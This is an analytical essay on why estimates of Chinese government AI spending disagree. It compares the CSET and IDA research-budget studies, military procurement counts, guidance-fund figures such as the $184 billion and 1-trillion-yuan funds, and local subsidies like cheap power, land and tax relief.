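Their confidence in the second claim seems justified. Spending even $20 billion on AI would have taken almost a third of all reported public research and development spending, in a country that was also paying for work on aircraft, energy, medicine and space. Chinese officials are also unlikely to have underreported research spending on that scale, because they were under pressure to raise it and had more reason to exaggerate. Even if the key programmes' AI share were the full 13% given by the generous standard, spending on civilian AI research would have been only about $7 billion.

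Acharya and Arnold's estimate of Chinese spending in 2018, $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, is too wide to show which country was ahead. They said that Chinese spending that year was of the same order of magnitude as planned American spending for fiscal 2020, and that China was probably not dramatically outspending the United States.

### How IDA reached $138 million

The second team worked at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre run by the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). Its report, *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019), examines which Chinese figures can fairly be compared with American ones and does not estimate a national total. A $15 billion AI fund announced by the city of Tianjin prompted the work. Commentators had drawn unfavourable comparisons between the fund and US federal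 AI research, although the fund was not annual, came from a city rather than the central government, covered more than research, and had not yet been spent.

*A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu et al., 2020) turned these objections into four tests of whether Chinese spending was comparable with US federal spending on AI research. The money had to come from the central government, focus on AI, focus on research and development, and be viable, meaning that the government was likely to provide it. To judge viability, the paper graded each figure as actual, estimated, budgeted or aspirational.

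The framework had proposed counting all self-described AI projects. By 2020 NITRD had just published its first AI figures, so Colvin and colleagues adopted its stricter definition of core AI instead. Under that definition, a Chinese project to build an autonomous car would count as robotics, and a smart-city project as networked systems.

They then examined four ways in which the Chinese government awards research or investment money by open competition:

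- **The National Natural Science Foundation.** The team collected award records from the foundation's website for seven programmes, which made up about 70% of its direct research funding. Five funding codes, including machine learning and natural language processing, matched core AI. They held 210 million yuan, or $32 million. Of the four, only this money passed all the tests.
- **The National Key R&D Programmes.** The team found descriptions and awards for 62 programmes, with 1,216 projects worth 21.98 billion yuan. A keyword search picked out 61 projects, but after reading the descriptions the team classified only 11 as core AI. These were worth 162 million yuan, or $24 million. The comparison was partial, because local governments also sponsor some projects and the documents often don't identify who paid.
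- **The Megaprojects**, which are large national efforts to make breakthroughs in chosen technologies. One, launched for AI, had a budget of 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. Ten tasks matched core AI, so the team assigned ten-sixteenths of the budget, or $82 million, to them. Nobody outside the government knew how the money was really divided.
- **Guidance funds.** These failed the comparison because a company can spend a fund's investment on anything.

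The first three add up to $138 million. Well over half of that comes from the AI Megaproject, whose budget covers the full planned length of its projects, three to five years. The total is therefore closer to a sum of commitments than to one year's cash spending.

Colvin and colleagues called $138 million a lower bound. The figure leaves out AI research within projects that are mainly about another subject, contributions that research institutes had to make from their own funds, and some research programmes that the team could not trace. It also excludes defence spending and the steady funding that goes to universities and to institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

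They concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the national total from public sources. The science foundation and the key programmes accounted for only about 10% of the $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on non-defence research in 2018, and the rest would be harder to examine because these were among the most transparent parts of the system. Both teams had also picked programmes already known to fund AI, so applying those programmes' AI shares to the rest of the budget could overstate the total.

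Even the best-documented Chinese spending is hard to compare with its US equivalent because grants cover different costs in each country. US National Science Foundation grants can cover up to two months of a senior researcher's salary, while grants from its Chinese counterpart cannot pay senior researchers at all.

### How much depends on the definition

Acharya and Arnold estimated that central and local governments spent $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion on all civilian AI research, while Colvin and colleagues added up spending on core AI in a few central programmes and got $138 million. Most of the gap comes from this difference in scope.

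Colvin and colleagues compared the two studies programme by programme. The dollar amounts in the table are in millions, and the percentages are shares of the money each team examined.

| Programme | IDA: AI funding | IDA: share | CSET: AI funding | CSET: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation | 32 | 1.0% | 18–54 | 1.1–3.2% |
| National Key R&D Programmes | 24 | 0.7% | 62–267 | 3–13% |
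| AI Megaproject | 82 | 63% | 131 | 100% |
| Total | 138 | – | 211–452 | – |

CSET's estimates are 1.5 to 3.3 times IDA's for the same programmes. The estimates are roughly similar for the science foundation but differ much more for the key programmes, where CSET's method is also most sensitive.

Replacing CSET's AI share of 3% to 10% with IDA's 0.7% cuts the estimate of spending on applied AI research from between 11 billion and 37 billion yuan to about 2.6 billion, a factor of between 4 and 14. Both calculations use the Finance Ministry's total of 371.8 billion yuan and assume that the key programmes are representative. They differ because IDA used a stricter definition and a somewhat larger sample.

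Sample size probably explains little of this difference. Besides the 11 core AI projects, the IDA team's keyword search found 33 projects, worth 610 million yuan, that belonged under other NITRD headings, including large-scale data, robotics and health technology. Adding them to the core projects raises the share from 0.7% to 3.5%, slightly above the 3% CSET found using its strict standard. The two teams seem to have found similar amounts of AI-related work but disagreed about how much of it to count as AI.

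Counting a smart-transport project in full overstates spending on AI research, because much of the money may go to sensors and roadside equipment, but leaving the project out understates that spending if it also funds new vision software. The American figures include such projects in the AI crosscut, which was about half the size of core AI in the fiscal 2020 request. If the same proportion held in China, the 2.6 billion yuan would rise to about 3.9 billion, still far below CSET's minimum.

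The choice of definition can determine which country appears to be ahead. Applying IDA's shares for both basic and applied research to the Finance Ministry totals gives about $0.47 billion of Chinese civilian core AI research in 2018, less than the $0.63 billion of core AI that American agencies outside the Pentagon reported for fiscal 2019. CSET's shares give $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion, up to five times the $1.1 billion for the same American agencies with the crosscut included.

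Colvin and colleagues warned against extending their shares to the whole budget, as the first comparison does. The Chinese totals also include local governments, while the American ones leave out the states. Still, any judgment about which government spent more in 2018 first requires deciding whether to count spending on robots and smart cities.

### Estimates from military contracts

Another method is to count what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, tries to buy, which avoids the Finance Ministry's unexplained money. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) draws on 66,207 procurement notices that the PLA and state-owned defence companies published between April and November 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contracts. A search of the contract names for words such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", with irrelevant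 results removed, found 343 (1.9%) that related to AI or autonomy.

CSET's study then applied that percentage, 1.9%, to the PLA's equipment budget. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion. Equipment had taken about 41% of the budget in 2017, the last year with a published breakdown, so CSET estimated equipment spending at $86 billion and AI spending at $1.6 billion. CSET calls the AI figure a floor and says the PLA probably spends more.

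The calculation assumes that AI's share of spending equals its 1.9% share of contracts, but its share of spending could easily be much smaller. The 205 AI contracts whose notices gave a value averaged $240,000, ranging from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform that manages drone data. At that average, all 343 AI contracts would have totaled about $82 million over eight months, or roughly $120 million a year. The PLA's equipment budget also pays for warships and fighter aircraft, each of which costs as much as hundreds or thousands of these contracts.

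The true figure could also be higher than $1.6 billion. About a quarter of the notices were classified as confidential or secret, and Fedasiuk and colleagues thought it likely that the most expensive AI projects were classified. A count of finished equipment would also miss most of the money spent on developing AI systems. The estimate also depends on which buyers are counted. Defence companies, research institutes and regional commands awarded most of the public contracts, but about one in 20 contracts from the PLA's five main service branches was for AI. Applying that share to the equipment budget would give $4.3 billion. The $1.6 billion figure is therefore a rough guess that could be too high or too low, not a lower bound.

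Fedasiuk and colleagues suggested that Chinese military AI spending lay somewhere between an estimate of equipment purchases in about 2021 and Acharya and Arnold's $2.7 billion upper limit for defence AI research in 2018. These are mostly different kinds of spending, so adding them would make more sense than treating them as the ends of a range.

They also judged Chinese military AI spending to be about equal to American spending. For the United States, they cited estimates of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. More than a third of the Chinese AI contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, so a fair comparison should probably count at least part of the American spending on unmanned and autonomous systems. Counting all of it brings the American total to between $2.5 billion and $4.8 billion.

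### Updates and access to data

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected a newer set of contracts for CSET. They found 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that included a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The researchers did not scale this up to the whole defence budget, and they warned that the notices might not be representative.

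Notices from January to April 2023 are missing from the new data, so only May to December can be compared across years. In those months, the number of AI awards rose by 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, and their stated value rose by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. McFaul and colleagues concluded that the PLA had significantly expanded its AI purchases.

A rise in the number of contract notices the PLA publishes may reflect higher spending, but it can also have other causes. The PLA publishes some of its needs openly to attract companies that have not worked with it before. If it began to advertise contracts that it had previously awarded in private, the count would rise even if spending did not.

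The difference between the 343 contracts of 2020 and the 1,039 of 2023 also does not show that purchases tripled, because the two sets were compiled differently. The earlier set included purchases by state-owned defence companies, while the later one covers notices published by the PLA. In 2021 the researchers searched contract names for keywords and checked the results, and in 2025 they also used large language models to classify documents.

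Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, an earlier stage of the process in which the PLA describes what it wants to buy. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes, and none was for a major weapons system. The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants, including tools to detect American ships and submarines, but they do not show that the PLA signed a contract or paid for anything.

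None of this work extends the 2018 estimates of research spending. Acharya and Arnold hoped to add earlier and later years, and Colvin and colleagues suggested further research on local governments. CSET's three studies cover military procurement, so adding their contract values to a research estimate for 2018 would not produce a time series. The only sign of a trend in the 2018 studies comes from a keyword search by Acharya and Arnold, which suggested that AI-related grants from the science foundation roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018. Like the rising totals in American records, this increase could partly reflect researchers describing existing work as AI.

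Anyone repeating the CSET calculation for a recent year would have to decide whether to update its keywords. The 2018 list included "support vector machine" but not "large language model", so reusing it would miss much of today's AI research. But if the list changed, the new estimate would no longer be comparable with the old one. The safest approach would be to apply the new list to the old grants as well, which requires the original records to still be available.

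Probasco and colleagues report that the Chinese military procurement requests they used are "no longer accessible online". For that reason, and because the documents are sensitive, they left out citations to individual requests. Other researchers therefore can't check the classification against the original web pages, although CSET published the raw contract data behind its 2021 study. If the PLA publishes fewer notices in future, a count of public contracts could fall while actual spending rises.

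## Chinese government guidance funds

The largest figures quoted for Chinese state support of AI come from guidance funds. These funds buy stakes in companies, so neither of the two 2018 estimates of research spending included them. Acharya and Arnold thought the funds might be putting at most a few billion dollars a year into private AI companies. More recent figures are much higher, at $184 billion for past investments in AI firms and $138 billion for a single fund announced in 2025. Much of the gap comes from differences in whether the figures count money promised, raised or invested, and in whose money they include.

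### From announcement to exit

The official definition of these funds comes from *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), trial rules developed under a 2025 policy. A government at any level sets up a fund with money from its budget, alone or with outside investors, and the fund supports chosen industries by buying equity or using similar market methods.

A ministry, province or city first announces the fund and its target size. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a CSET study by Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), reports that most sponsors plan to raise 70% to 80% of the target from other investors and pay the rest themselves. Headlines usually give the full target, most of which the government hopes others will provide.

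The sponsor then looks for those investors, whose money Chinese officials call "social capital". Many of them are state-owned companies and banks, although the term suggests private money. In the first phase of China's national chip fund, which had no private investors, the Finance Ministry held 26%, an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank held 23% and the state tobacco company held 14%. Counting only the ministry's share as government money gives a total about a quarter as large as counting every state-owned investor's share. Colvin and colleagues treat state-owned companies as businesses because outsiders can't tell which of their investments the government pushed them to make.

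The second reported figure, the amount raised, is closer to real spending than the target but can still include pledges that investors have not yet paid. Colvin and colleagues could not establish when sponsors hand over their own share. They might do so when they approve a fund's manager, or only when the manager makes a first investment.

Next the fund invests, either directly in companies or in other funds (sub-funds) that choose the companies. This can take years. Premier Li Keqiang announced a national fund for emerging industries in January 2015, the first call for sub-fund managers came in June 2016, and the first three sub-funds started in early 2017. A yearly series could put that money in 2015, 2017 or later, depending on which step it records.

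Finally, the fund sells its stakes, which investors call an exit. Most funds are planned to last eight to ten years. The government shares the losses if the companies fail, but it often accepts a capped return if they succeed, which leaves more of the profit for its partners.

Counting becomes harder when one fund invests in another. Suppose a city announces a fund of 10 billion yuan and pays in 2 billion, and state banks and companies add 4 billion. The fund puts 1 billion directly into companies and 3 billion into a sub-fund, and keeps 2 billion in the bank. The sub-fund raises another 6 billion elsewhere and invests 6 billion of its 9 billion total in companies. The following figures all describe this one programme.

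| Figure | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Announced target | 10 |
| Capital of both funds, added together | 15 |
| Capital of both funds, each yuan counted once | 12 |
| Investments by both funds, added together | 10 |
| Money that has reached companies | 7 |
| City budget money paid in | 2 |
| City budget money that has reached companies | 1 |

Both totals are inflated because of the 3 billion yuan that moved between the funds. The last row assumes that each investor's money is spread evenly. The city supplied a third of the first fund, which put 1 billion yuan into companies directly and another 2 billion through the sub-fund.

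Real funds overlap in the same way. For example, the third phase of the chip fund helped to finance a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan in January 2025, according to Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025). Adding the two funds' sizes therefore counts some money twice. China Money Network ranks funds by target size, not by the capital that investors have committed, and gives one size for a fund and another for the whole cluster of funds around it.

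### How far the funds fall short

By early 2020, Chinese officials had set up 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). According to Luong and colleagues, these funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion), or 43% of the target. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) also found that funds raised far less than planned, especially away from the coast.

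Even the amount raised is uncertain. The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China* gives totals from two commercial databases for the middle of 2019. Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm that is also the source of the 2020 figures, counted 1,686 funds that had raised 4 trillion yuan. ChinaVenture counted 1,311 funds that had raised 2 trillion yuan. ChinaVenture had 78% as many funds but only half the money, so missing small funds probably don't explain the whole difference.

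Some funds did not invest the money they raised as planned. In 2018 China's National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture funds and found that one in six had never made an investment. Colvin and colleagues describe a 72-billion-yuan national fund, set up in 2016 to invest alongside companies, that had invested only about a tenth of its capital as planned. At the end of 2017 it held 89% of its money in wealth management products, savings investments sold by banks and other financial firms.

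Luong and colleagues attribute much of this to how local governments started their funds. Between 2015 and 2018 Beijing was promoting guidance funds and restricting other kinds of local spending, and officials copied one another. Many regions set up AI funds even though they had few AI companies. Some managers then bought into companies that barely met the funds' rules. Others avoided risk. One financial news outlet found that only a quarter of guidance fund investments were in seed-stage or start-up companies, although many funds exist to support such companies.

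The study still doesn't dismiss the funds. Some had professional managers and were raising and investing large sums, and the government has tried to fix the rest. State Council guidelines from 2025 address several of the same problems, including timid managers, official interference in investment decisions, and local governments that use their funds to poach companies from their neighbours. But a target set in 2017 is poor evidence of what a fund spent that year or later.

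### Tracing the money to AI companies

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed data on AI. It combines the Zero2IPO and ChinaVenture databases with Tianyancha, which holds about 80 million Chinese company registration records, including past and present shareholders. The combined dataset covers 1,863 government funds with total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023.

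The guidance funds invested 73% of their money through intermediaries, so their direct investments were mostly in other funds. Beraja and colleagues therefore traced shareholdings through up to four layers of ownership, stopping earlier if they reached a company that produced something. This linked over 90% of the money to 45,419 such companies through 6,514 intermediate funds.

They identified AI companies by searching the business description in each registration record. The keywords included "machine learning", "facial recognition" and "neural networks", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million registered companies matched. The government funds had invested in 9,623 of them, through more than 20,000 transactions worth $184 billion in all.

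That is a very broad definition of AI. It would include a maker of factory equipment whose registration mentions automation, and all investment in that company would count as AI investment. NITRD would place much of this work under robotics or other headings, and would count only the research. AI companies received 21% of private venture money and 23% of government fund money, which suggests that government funds as a whole did not favour AI much more than private investors did, though a few government funds invested only in AI.

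The funds' geography also bears on whether they are a response to the United States. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces. Government funds are spread across the country much as AI companies are, and the provinces where they are over-represented are poorer ones. AI companies in those provinces also get a larger share of their government venture money from local funds. Many of these funds must invest locally or face pressure to do so. When the government of a poor inland city buys a stake in a local software company, it is more likely to be seeking growth and jobs than reacting to US federal spending.

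The timing also suggests that the funds were not part of a reciprocal buildup. Local governments created an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018 but only 115 a year since 2019, a drop that Beraja and colleagues attribute mainly to a slower economy and stricter rules. US federal funding for AI research was rising in those years. However, the number of new funds is a poor measure of spending, and the funds' investments in AI companies kept growing, as one would expect if the funds take years to invest what they raise.

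Private investors often followed the government funds. Of the 9,623 AI companies, 4,115 also received private venture money, and in about 71% of these cases the government invested first. Direct investments seem to have mattered most. Companies backed directly by their hometown government fund were 21 percentage points more likely to attract private money later than those backed by an out-of-town government fund only through other funds. The gap was larger for companies that had produced little software beforehand, which private investors presumably knew less about.

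Beraja and colleagues interpret this as a signaling effect, in which private investors learn from the government's choice of company. But the government may have picked companies that private investors would have backed anyway. Luong and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found guidance funds instead pushed private money out of China's mature venture markets. If the signal is real, government funds raise AI investment by more than the amount they invest, but the extra investment is private.

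### Why the published figures disagree

Sources differ on the Beraja study's AI total. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve note, reports that $184 billion went to nearly 10,000 companies, and Stanford HAI gives the same dollar figure. But Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by a Stanford centre on China's economy, says that 23% of $912 billion went to 1.4 million AI companies, which would be about $210 billion.

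The 1.4 million figure covers all the companies in China whose registrations matched the keywords, and fewer than 1% of them received government venture money. The funds invested in only 45,419 companies of any kind. The mistake of counting all 1.4 million as recipients probably comes from the paper's introduction, which mentions the 1.4 million companies and then says that "these" account for 23% of the amount invested. The mistake affects conclusions about how the money was used, because $184 billion across 9,623 companies averages about $19 million each, while $210 billion across 1.4 million would average $150,000.

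The gap between $184 billion and $210 billion most likely comes from applying the percentage to the wrong total. If $184 billion is 23% of the total, the total is about $800 billion, which is 88% of $912 billion. Some of the funds' capital was probably still uninvested in 2023, and the team could not trace every investment to a company. Either would make the total smaller than $912 billion. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but $184 billion is the better figure to quote because the authors state it directly.

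The $912 billion seems more likely to be the funds' total capital than the amount they invested over a decade, though the paper describes it both ways. The figure fits well with the $672 billion that a similar number of funds had raised by early 2020, and many funds had trouble investing what they raised. Stanford HAI's description of the money as "deployed" is therefore probably too strong. Haag attributes the $912 billion to local government funds, but the data also include national ones.

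None of these totals measures public money alone. Luong and colleagues put the sponsor's planned share at 20% to 30%, while Beraja and colleagues say the government supplies most of the money. By the first estimate, government budgets provided perhaps $37 billion to $55 billion of the $184 billion. By the second, they provided more than $92 billion. The paper's text also does not specify how the dataset counts investments made through sub-funds. If a government fund owns a fifth of a sub-fund that invests $100 million in an AI company, the dataset might record the full $100 million or only the government fund's $20 million share.

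### Whether the data give yearly figures

Testing for reciprocal spending requires annual figures. Beraja and colleagues published theirs only as a chart, which shows how much government funds invested in AI companies each year and how many companies received investment. They describe steady growth since 2015. The paper's tables contain regression results but no yearly amounts, so another researcher would have to estimate values from the chart, ask the authors for the data, or rebuild the series from the commercial databases.

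A series recovered from the chart would have serious limits. It would mix central and local government money with money from state companies and private partners, and it would end in mid-2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. It would also record when money reached companies, which may be years after a government decided to provide it. The date of the decision is more useful for testing whether Beijing reacted to something Washington did.

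The total is also hard to reconcile with earlier estimates. If the funds had made all $184 billion of their AI investments from 2015 onwards, they would have averaged about $22 billion a year. Colvin and colleagues used data on start-up investment to estimate that guidance funds invested at most about $6 billion in AI companies in 2018, reasoning that the funds could not have invested more than all venture investors together.

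The broad keywords could explain much of this gap, because the commercial figures that Colvin and colleagues used cover AI start-ups, not every company with "automation" in its registration. Guidance funds also buy into mature companies, which data on start-ups would miss. The 2018 figure may also have been below the average. Comparing the $22 billion with American research spending means comparing investments in a very wide group of companies with grants for a narrow group of projects.

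### Tianjin's 100 billion yuan

In May 2018 the city of Tianjin announced plans for AI funds worth 100 billion yuan ($15.7 billion at the time). China Daily's *Tianjin to set up 100 billion yuan AI funds* reported that the total included a 30-billion-yuan sub-fund for smart devices and for upgrading traditional industries. A separate 10-billion-yuan fund was to support manufacturing. According to Chayora's *Tianjin city in China eyes US$16 billion fund for AI work*, the city planned to raise the 100 billion yuan from Chinese and foreign financial institutions, private companies and other investors.

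This fund prompted Colvin and colleagues to object to comparing Chinese announcements with American research budgets. Its headline figure was about 14 times the $1.1 billion that American agencies outside the Pentagon reported for fiscal 2019.

None of the reports gives the city's own share, but typical values show how much these objections matter. If Tianjin paid 20% to 30% of the target, spread over a fund life of eight to ten years, it would spend about $0.3 billion to $0.6 billion a year. If the fund also raised only 43% of its target, like guidance funds as a whole, and the city's contribution shrank in proportion, the range would fall to $0.14 billion to $0.25 billion a year. If the city instead paid its share of the full target over three years, it would spend $1.0 billion to $1.6 billion a year during that period and nothing afterward.

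Even the highest of these figures is about a tenth of the headline amount, so the headline was misleading. This doesn't show that Chinese local governments spent little on AI, because Tianjin is only one city and many others set up their own funds.

At least one database also lists the announcement in a misleading way. Global Trade Alert's *Municipal government releases plan promising $14bn to artificial intelligence (AI) industry* records a three-year Tianjin plan from October 2018 as a "financial grant". The plan very likely refers to the same 100 billion yuan, which was worth fewer dollars by then. Someone who compiled Chinese AI spending from news reports and this database could count the fund twice, once as a grant.

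### The national venture fund

In March 2025 China announced a 20-year national venture capital guidance fund of about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion). Haag describes it as money for AI and quantum technology. But the first preliminary agreements also covered chips, medicine, brain-computer interfaces, aerospace and energy, among other fields, according to *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on the fund's launch that December.

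The central government's share is 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), a tenth of the fund's headline figure of 1 trillion yuan, according to *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) and *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025). Local governments, state companies, banks and private investors are supposed to provide the rest.

The fund has three layers. A national company holds the central money and invests in three regional funds, which cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. The regional funds then invest in companies and in sub-funds. Officials expect more than 600 sub-funds, averaging no more than 1 billion yuan each, and at least 70% of their money must go to early-stage companies.

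These figures don't easily add up to 1 trillion yuan. Six hundred sub-funds of the largest permitted average size would hold 600 billion, and some of that would come from the regional funds, which get money from the national company. Press reports also disagree on the size of the regional funds. Ouyang wrote that the three were expected to exceed 50 billion yuan in total, while China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025), published two days later, put each at over 50 billion yuan. The second figure is more plausible, since the central government's 100 billion yuan is supposed to pass through these funds.

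By the launch, the regional funds had signed statements of intent with 49 sub-funds and 27 companies or projects. The Beijing-area fund changed its registered capital in February 2026 as insurance companies joined, according to Securities Times (2026). The insurers belong to the same state investment group as the firm that led the fund's management, so at least some of the "social capital" was also state money. Registered capital is the amount investors have agreed to pay, and they may not have paid it yet.

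In the same month, Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026) still called 1 trillion yuan an "estimated total scale". Huo Fupeng, who chairs the national company, had said at the launch that the central government was "fully funding" the national level. No total for money paid in or invested by late 2026 appears to be public.

Spread evenly over 20 years, the central government's contribution would be about $0.7 billion a year. If AI companies received 23% of it, as they did of earlier government venture money, they would get about $0.16 billion a year. But the government has no reason to pay evenly. If it paid everything in the first four years, it would contribute $3.5 billion a year, with about $0.8 billion of that going to AI companies, and then nothing for 16 years. Both schedules are consistent with the announcement, but they would produce very different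 yearly figures.

### Whether buying shares counts as spending

Since a guidance fund hopes to get its money back by selling its shares, it is debatable whether its investments are spending at all.

Colvin and colleagues had good reason to exclude these investments from a research total, but it is a weak reason to ignore them altogether. The companies receive money that they may have been unable to get elsewhere. A government trying to catch up with a rival in AI could reasonably choose to buy shares instead of awarding grants.

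One compromise is to count only the subsidy, meaning the value the government gives up by accepting worse terms than a private investor would. Suppose a fund invests 100 million yuan and gets exactly 100 million back after eight years. If private investors would have demanded 10% a year for the same risk, that repayment is worth 100/1.1⁸, or about 47 million, at the time of the investment, so the subsidy is about 53 million. If they would have accepted 5%, the subsidy is about 32 million. It is zero if the government expects the same return as private investors do. Capped returns suggest that the subsidy is often positive, but estimating it would require the terms of each investment.

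Some guidance fund investments are really loans. Luong and colleagues describe "debt disguised as equity", in which a fund appears to buy shares but arranges to be repaid like a lender. Other funds openly combine equity and debt. The city of Weifang, for instance, set up a fund for a company that made car transmissions and gave it 13.2 million yuan in equity and 100 million in debt. Adding up the money that passed through such a fund would greatly overstate what the government gave away.

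The gross amount invested is probably more useful than the subsidy for testing whether a government is reacting to a rival, because it shows how much money the government chose to commit and when. Researchers would then have to count the American government's stake in Intel the same way. With either measure, grants and share purchases belong in separate columns, since adding them together hides the difference.

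A third option is to subtract what the government gets back. This can reverse the apparent trend. If a fund invested 100 million yuan in 2016, sold those shares for the same amount in 2024 and made new investments of 80 million that year, its gross spending in 2024 was 80 million and its net spending was minus 20 million. Colvin and colleagues noted that most guidance funds were set up between 2014 and 2018, so their planned lives would end between about 2022 and 2028. Net spending could therefore fall in the years when a Chinese reaction to the American AI boom would be most likely to appear.

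## Chinese local subsidies and other support outside the research budget

Guidance funds are only one way Chinese cities and provinces support AI companies. Local governments also spent 66.1% of the 1,318.45 billion yuan (about $196 billion) that Chinese governments spent on science and technology in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' yearly communiqué, *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026). The central government spent the rest. The total was 4.4% higher than in 2024.

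The communiqué gives no figure for AI. It divides government spending only into central and local. It gives more detail on the country's total R&D spending, which includes companies' own research, but breaks it down by type of research, type of organisation, industry and region. A university's machine-learning project would be counted under basic research, higher education and its province, and readers could not separate it from the other research in any of those totals.

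One percent of the 2025 total is about 13 billion yuan ($2 billion). If AI's share had doubled from 3% to 6% in a year, AI spending would have risen by about 41 billion yuan, less than the 55.5 billion yuan increase in the total. The official figures would be the same whether or not this happened.

Even the total depends on the source. Liu's *2025年科学技术支出12062亿元* reports the Finance Ministry's figure for science spending in 2025 as 1,206.2 billion yuan, up 4.8%. That figure covers the general public budget, the main government account, while the communiqué's presumably includes money from other accounts. The two figures differ by about $17 billion, more than four times NITRD's total for US AI research in fiscal 2024.

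Mixing sources can also reverse a trend. The communiqué reports central spending of 447.3 billion yuan in 2025. The central budget for 2026 provides 426.4 billion, which *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (Wang, 2026) describes as a 10% increase. Comparing the two figures directly would instead show a 5% cut.

City figures are no easier to use. Shanghai's government spent 67.05 billion yuan on science in 2025, according to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality, which gives no separate amount for AI. Shanghai institutions also won about 6.9 billion yuan from the National Natural Science Foundation, the National Key R&D Programmes and the national major projects. The two American estimates for 2018 relied on central programmes like these because outsiders could examine their projects, but in Shanghai such programmes provide only about a tenth as much as the city's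 science budget.

### How to price local support

Local governments also help AI companies in ways that are not recorded as science spending. Estimating the value of this help requires comparing what a company pays or receives with what it would have paid or received without the help.

Cash is the simplest form of support. CSET's *In & Out of China* reports that the AI company iDeepWise won a competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash rewards and 20 million yuan in research subsidies over three years. Counting only the prize would miss almost all of that money.

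Some cities issue vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power. Suppose a city announces 100 million yuan of vouchers, each covering half of a bill, and companies redeem 40 million. The city has spent 40 million yuan, and the companies have bought 80 million yuan of computing. A news report would probably give the announced 100 million. If few companies apply, a cap on what each can claim widens the gap between announced and actual spending.

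China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists a 10-billion-yuan Shenzhen fund for AI and robotics under government spending. As a fund, it belongs in a separate column from grants and vouchers.

The value of cheap electricity is harder to estimate because it depends on how much power a data centre uses. One that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so a discount of 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour is worth about 88 million yuan a year. If it uses only 30% of that power, the discount is worth 26 million yuan. According to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, many Chinese data centres have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity since 2023.

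The calculation also needs a normal price for comparison, preferably what other large users in the same province pay. Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, cites Bank of America research that puts industrial electricity prices in China 30% to 60% below those in developed markets. But a low price isn't support for AI if a nearby steelworks pays the same price as the data centre. Even the comparison within a province can mislead if the province has surplus wind power that it could not sell for more.

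Land and rent raise the same difficulty. If a city sells a plot for 40 million yuan when an open auction would have brought 100 million, the 60 million subsidy does not appear in any budget. An analyst has to estimate the auction price from similar plots and decide whether to count the 60 million in the year of the sale or spread it over the life of the lease.

*China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) estimates tax relief by subtracting a company's actual tax rate from the standard 25% and multiplying the difference by its pre-tax profit. Officially recognised high-technology companies pay 15%, so one with a profit of 100 million yuan saves 10 million. Companies can also deduct 200 yuan from taxable profit for every 100 they spend on qualifying research, and at a 15% rate the extra deduction saves them 15 yuan. These are national rules, so local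 governments do not choose to offer them. A start-up with no profit has no tax to save that year, so this method would show almost no support for a loss-making AI laboratory, however generous the rules.

Public procurement is a subsidy only to the extent that the buyer overpays. In September 2025 the State Council gave domestically made goods a 20% price advantage in bids for government contracts. If a Chinese server maker bids 12 million yuan and a foreign one bids 10 million, the Chinese bid is treated as 9.6 million and wins. The government still pays 12 million, of which 2 million is the subsidy. Calculating the subsidy requires knowing the losing bid.

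DiPippo and colleagues also added up the subsidies that non-financial companies listed in mainland China report in their accounts. These rose from about 80 billion yuan in 2013 to 240 billion in 2022, then fell to 182 billion in 2025. In 2024 the biggest cuts were for industrial and information technology companies. Tax breaks for the listed companies also fell, from 367 billion yuan in 2022 to 308 billion in 2025.

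Domestic factors explain much of the change in local subsidies. Local governments used to raise a lot of money by selling land to developers, and that income collapsed with the property market. In March 2026 the State Council announced a national list of subsidies that local governments may not offer, partly to stop them from outbidding one another. A cut in local subsidies is therefore poor evidence that China has become less concerned about the United States.

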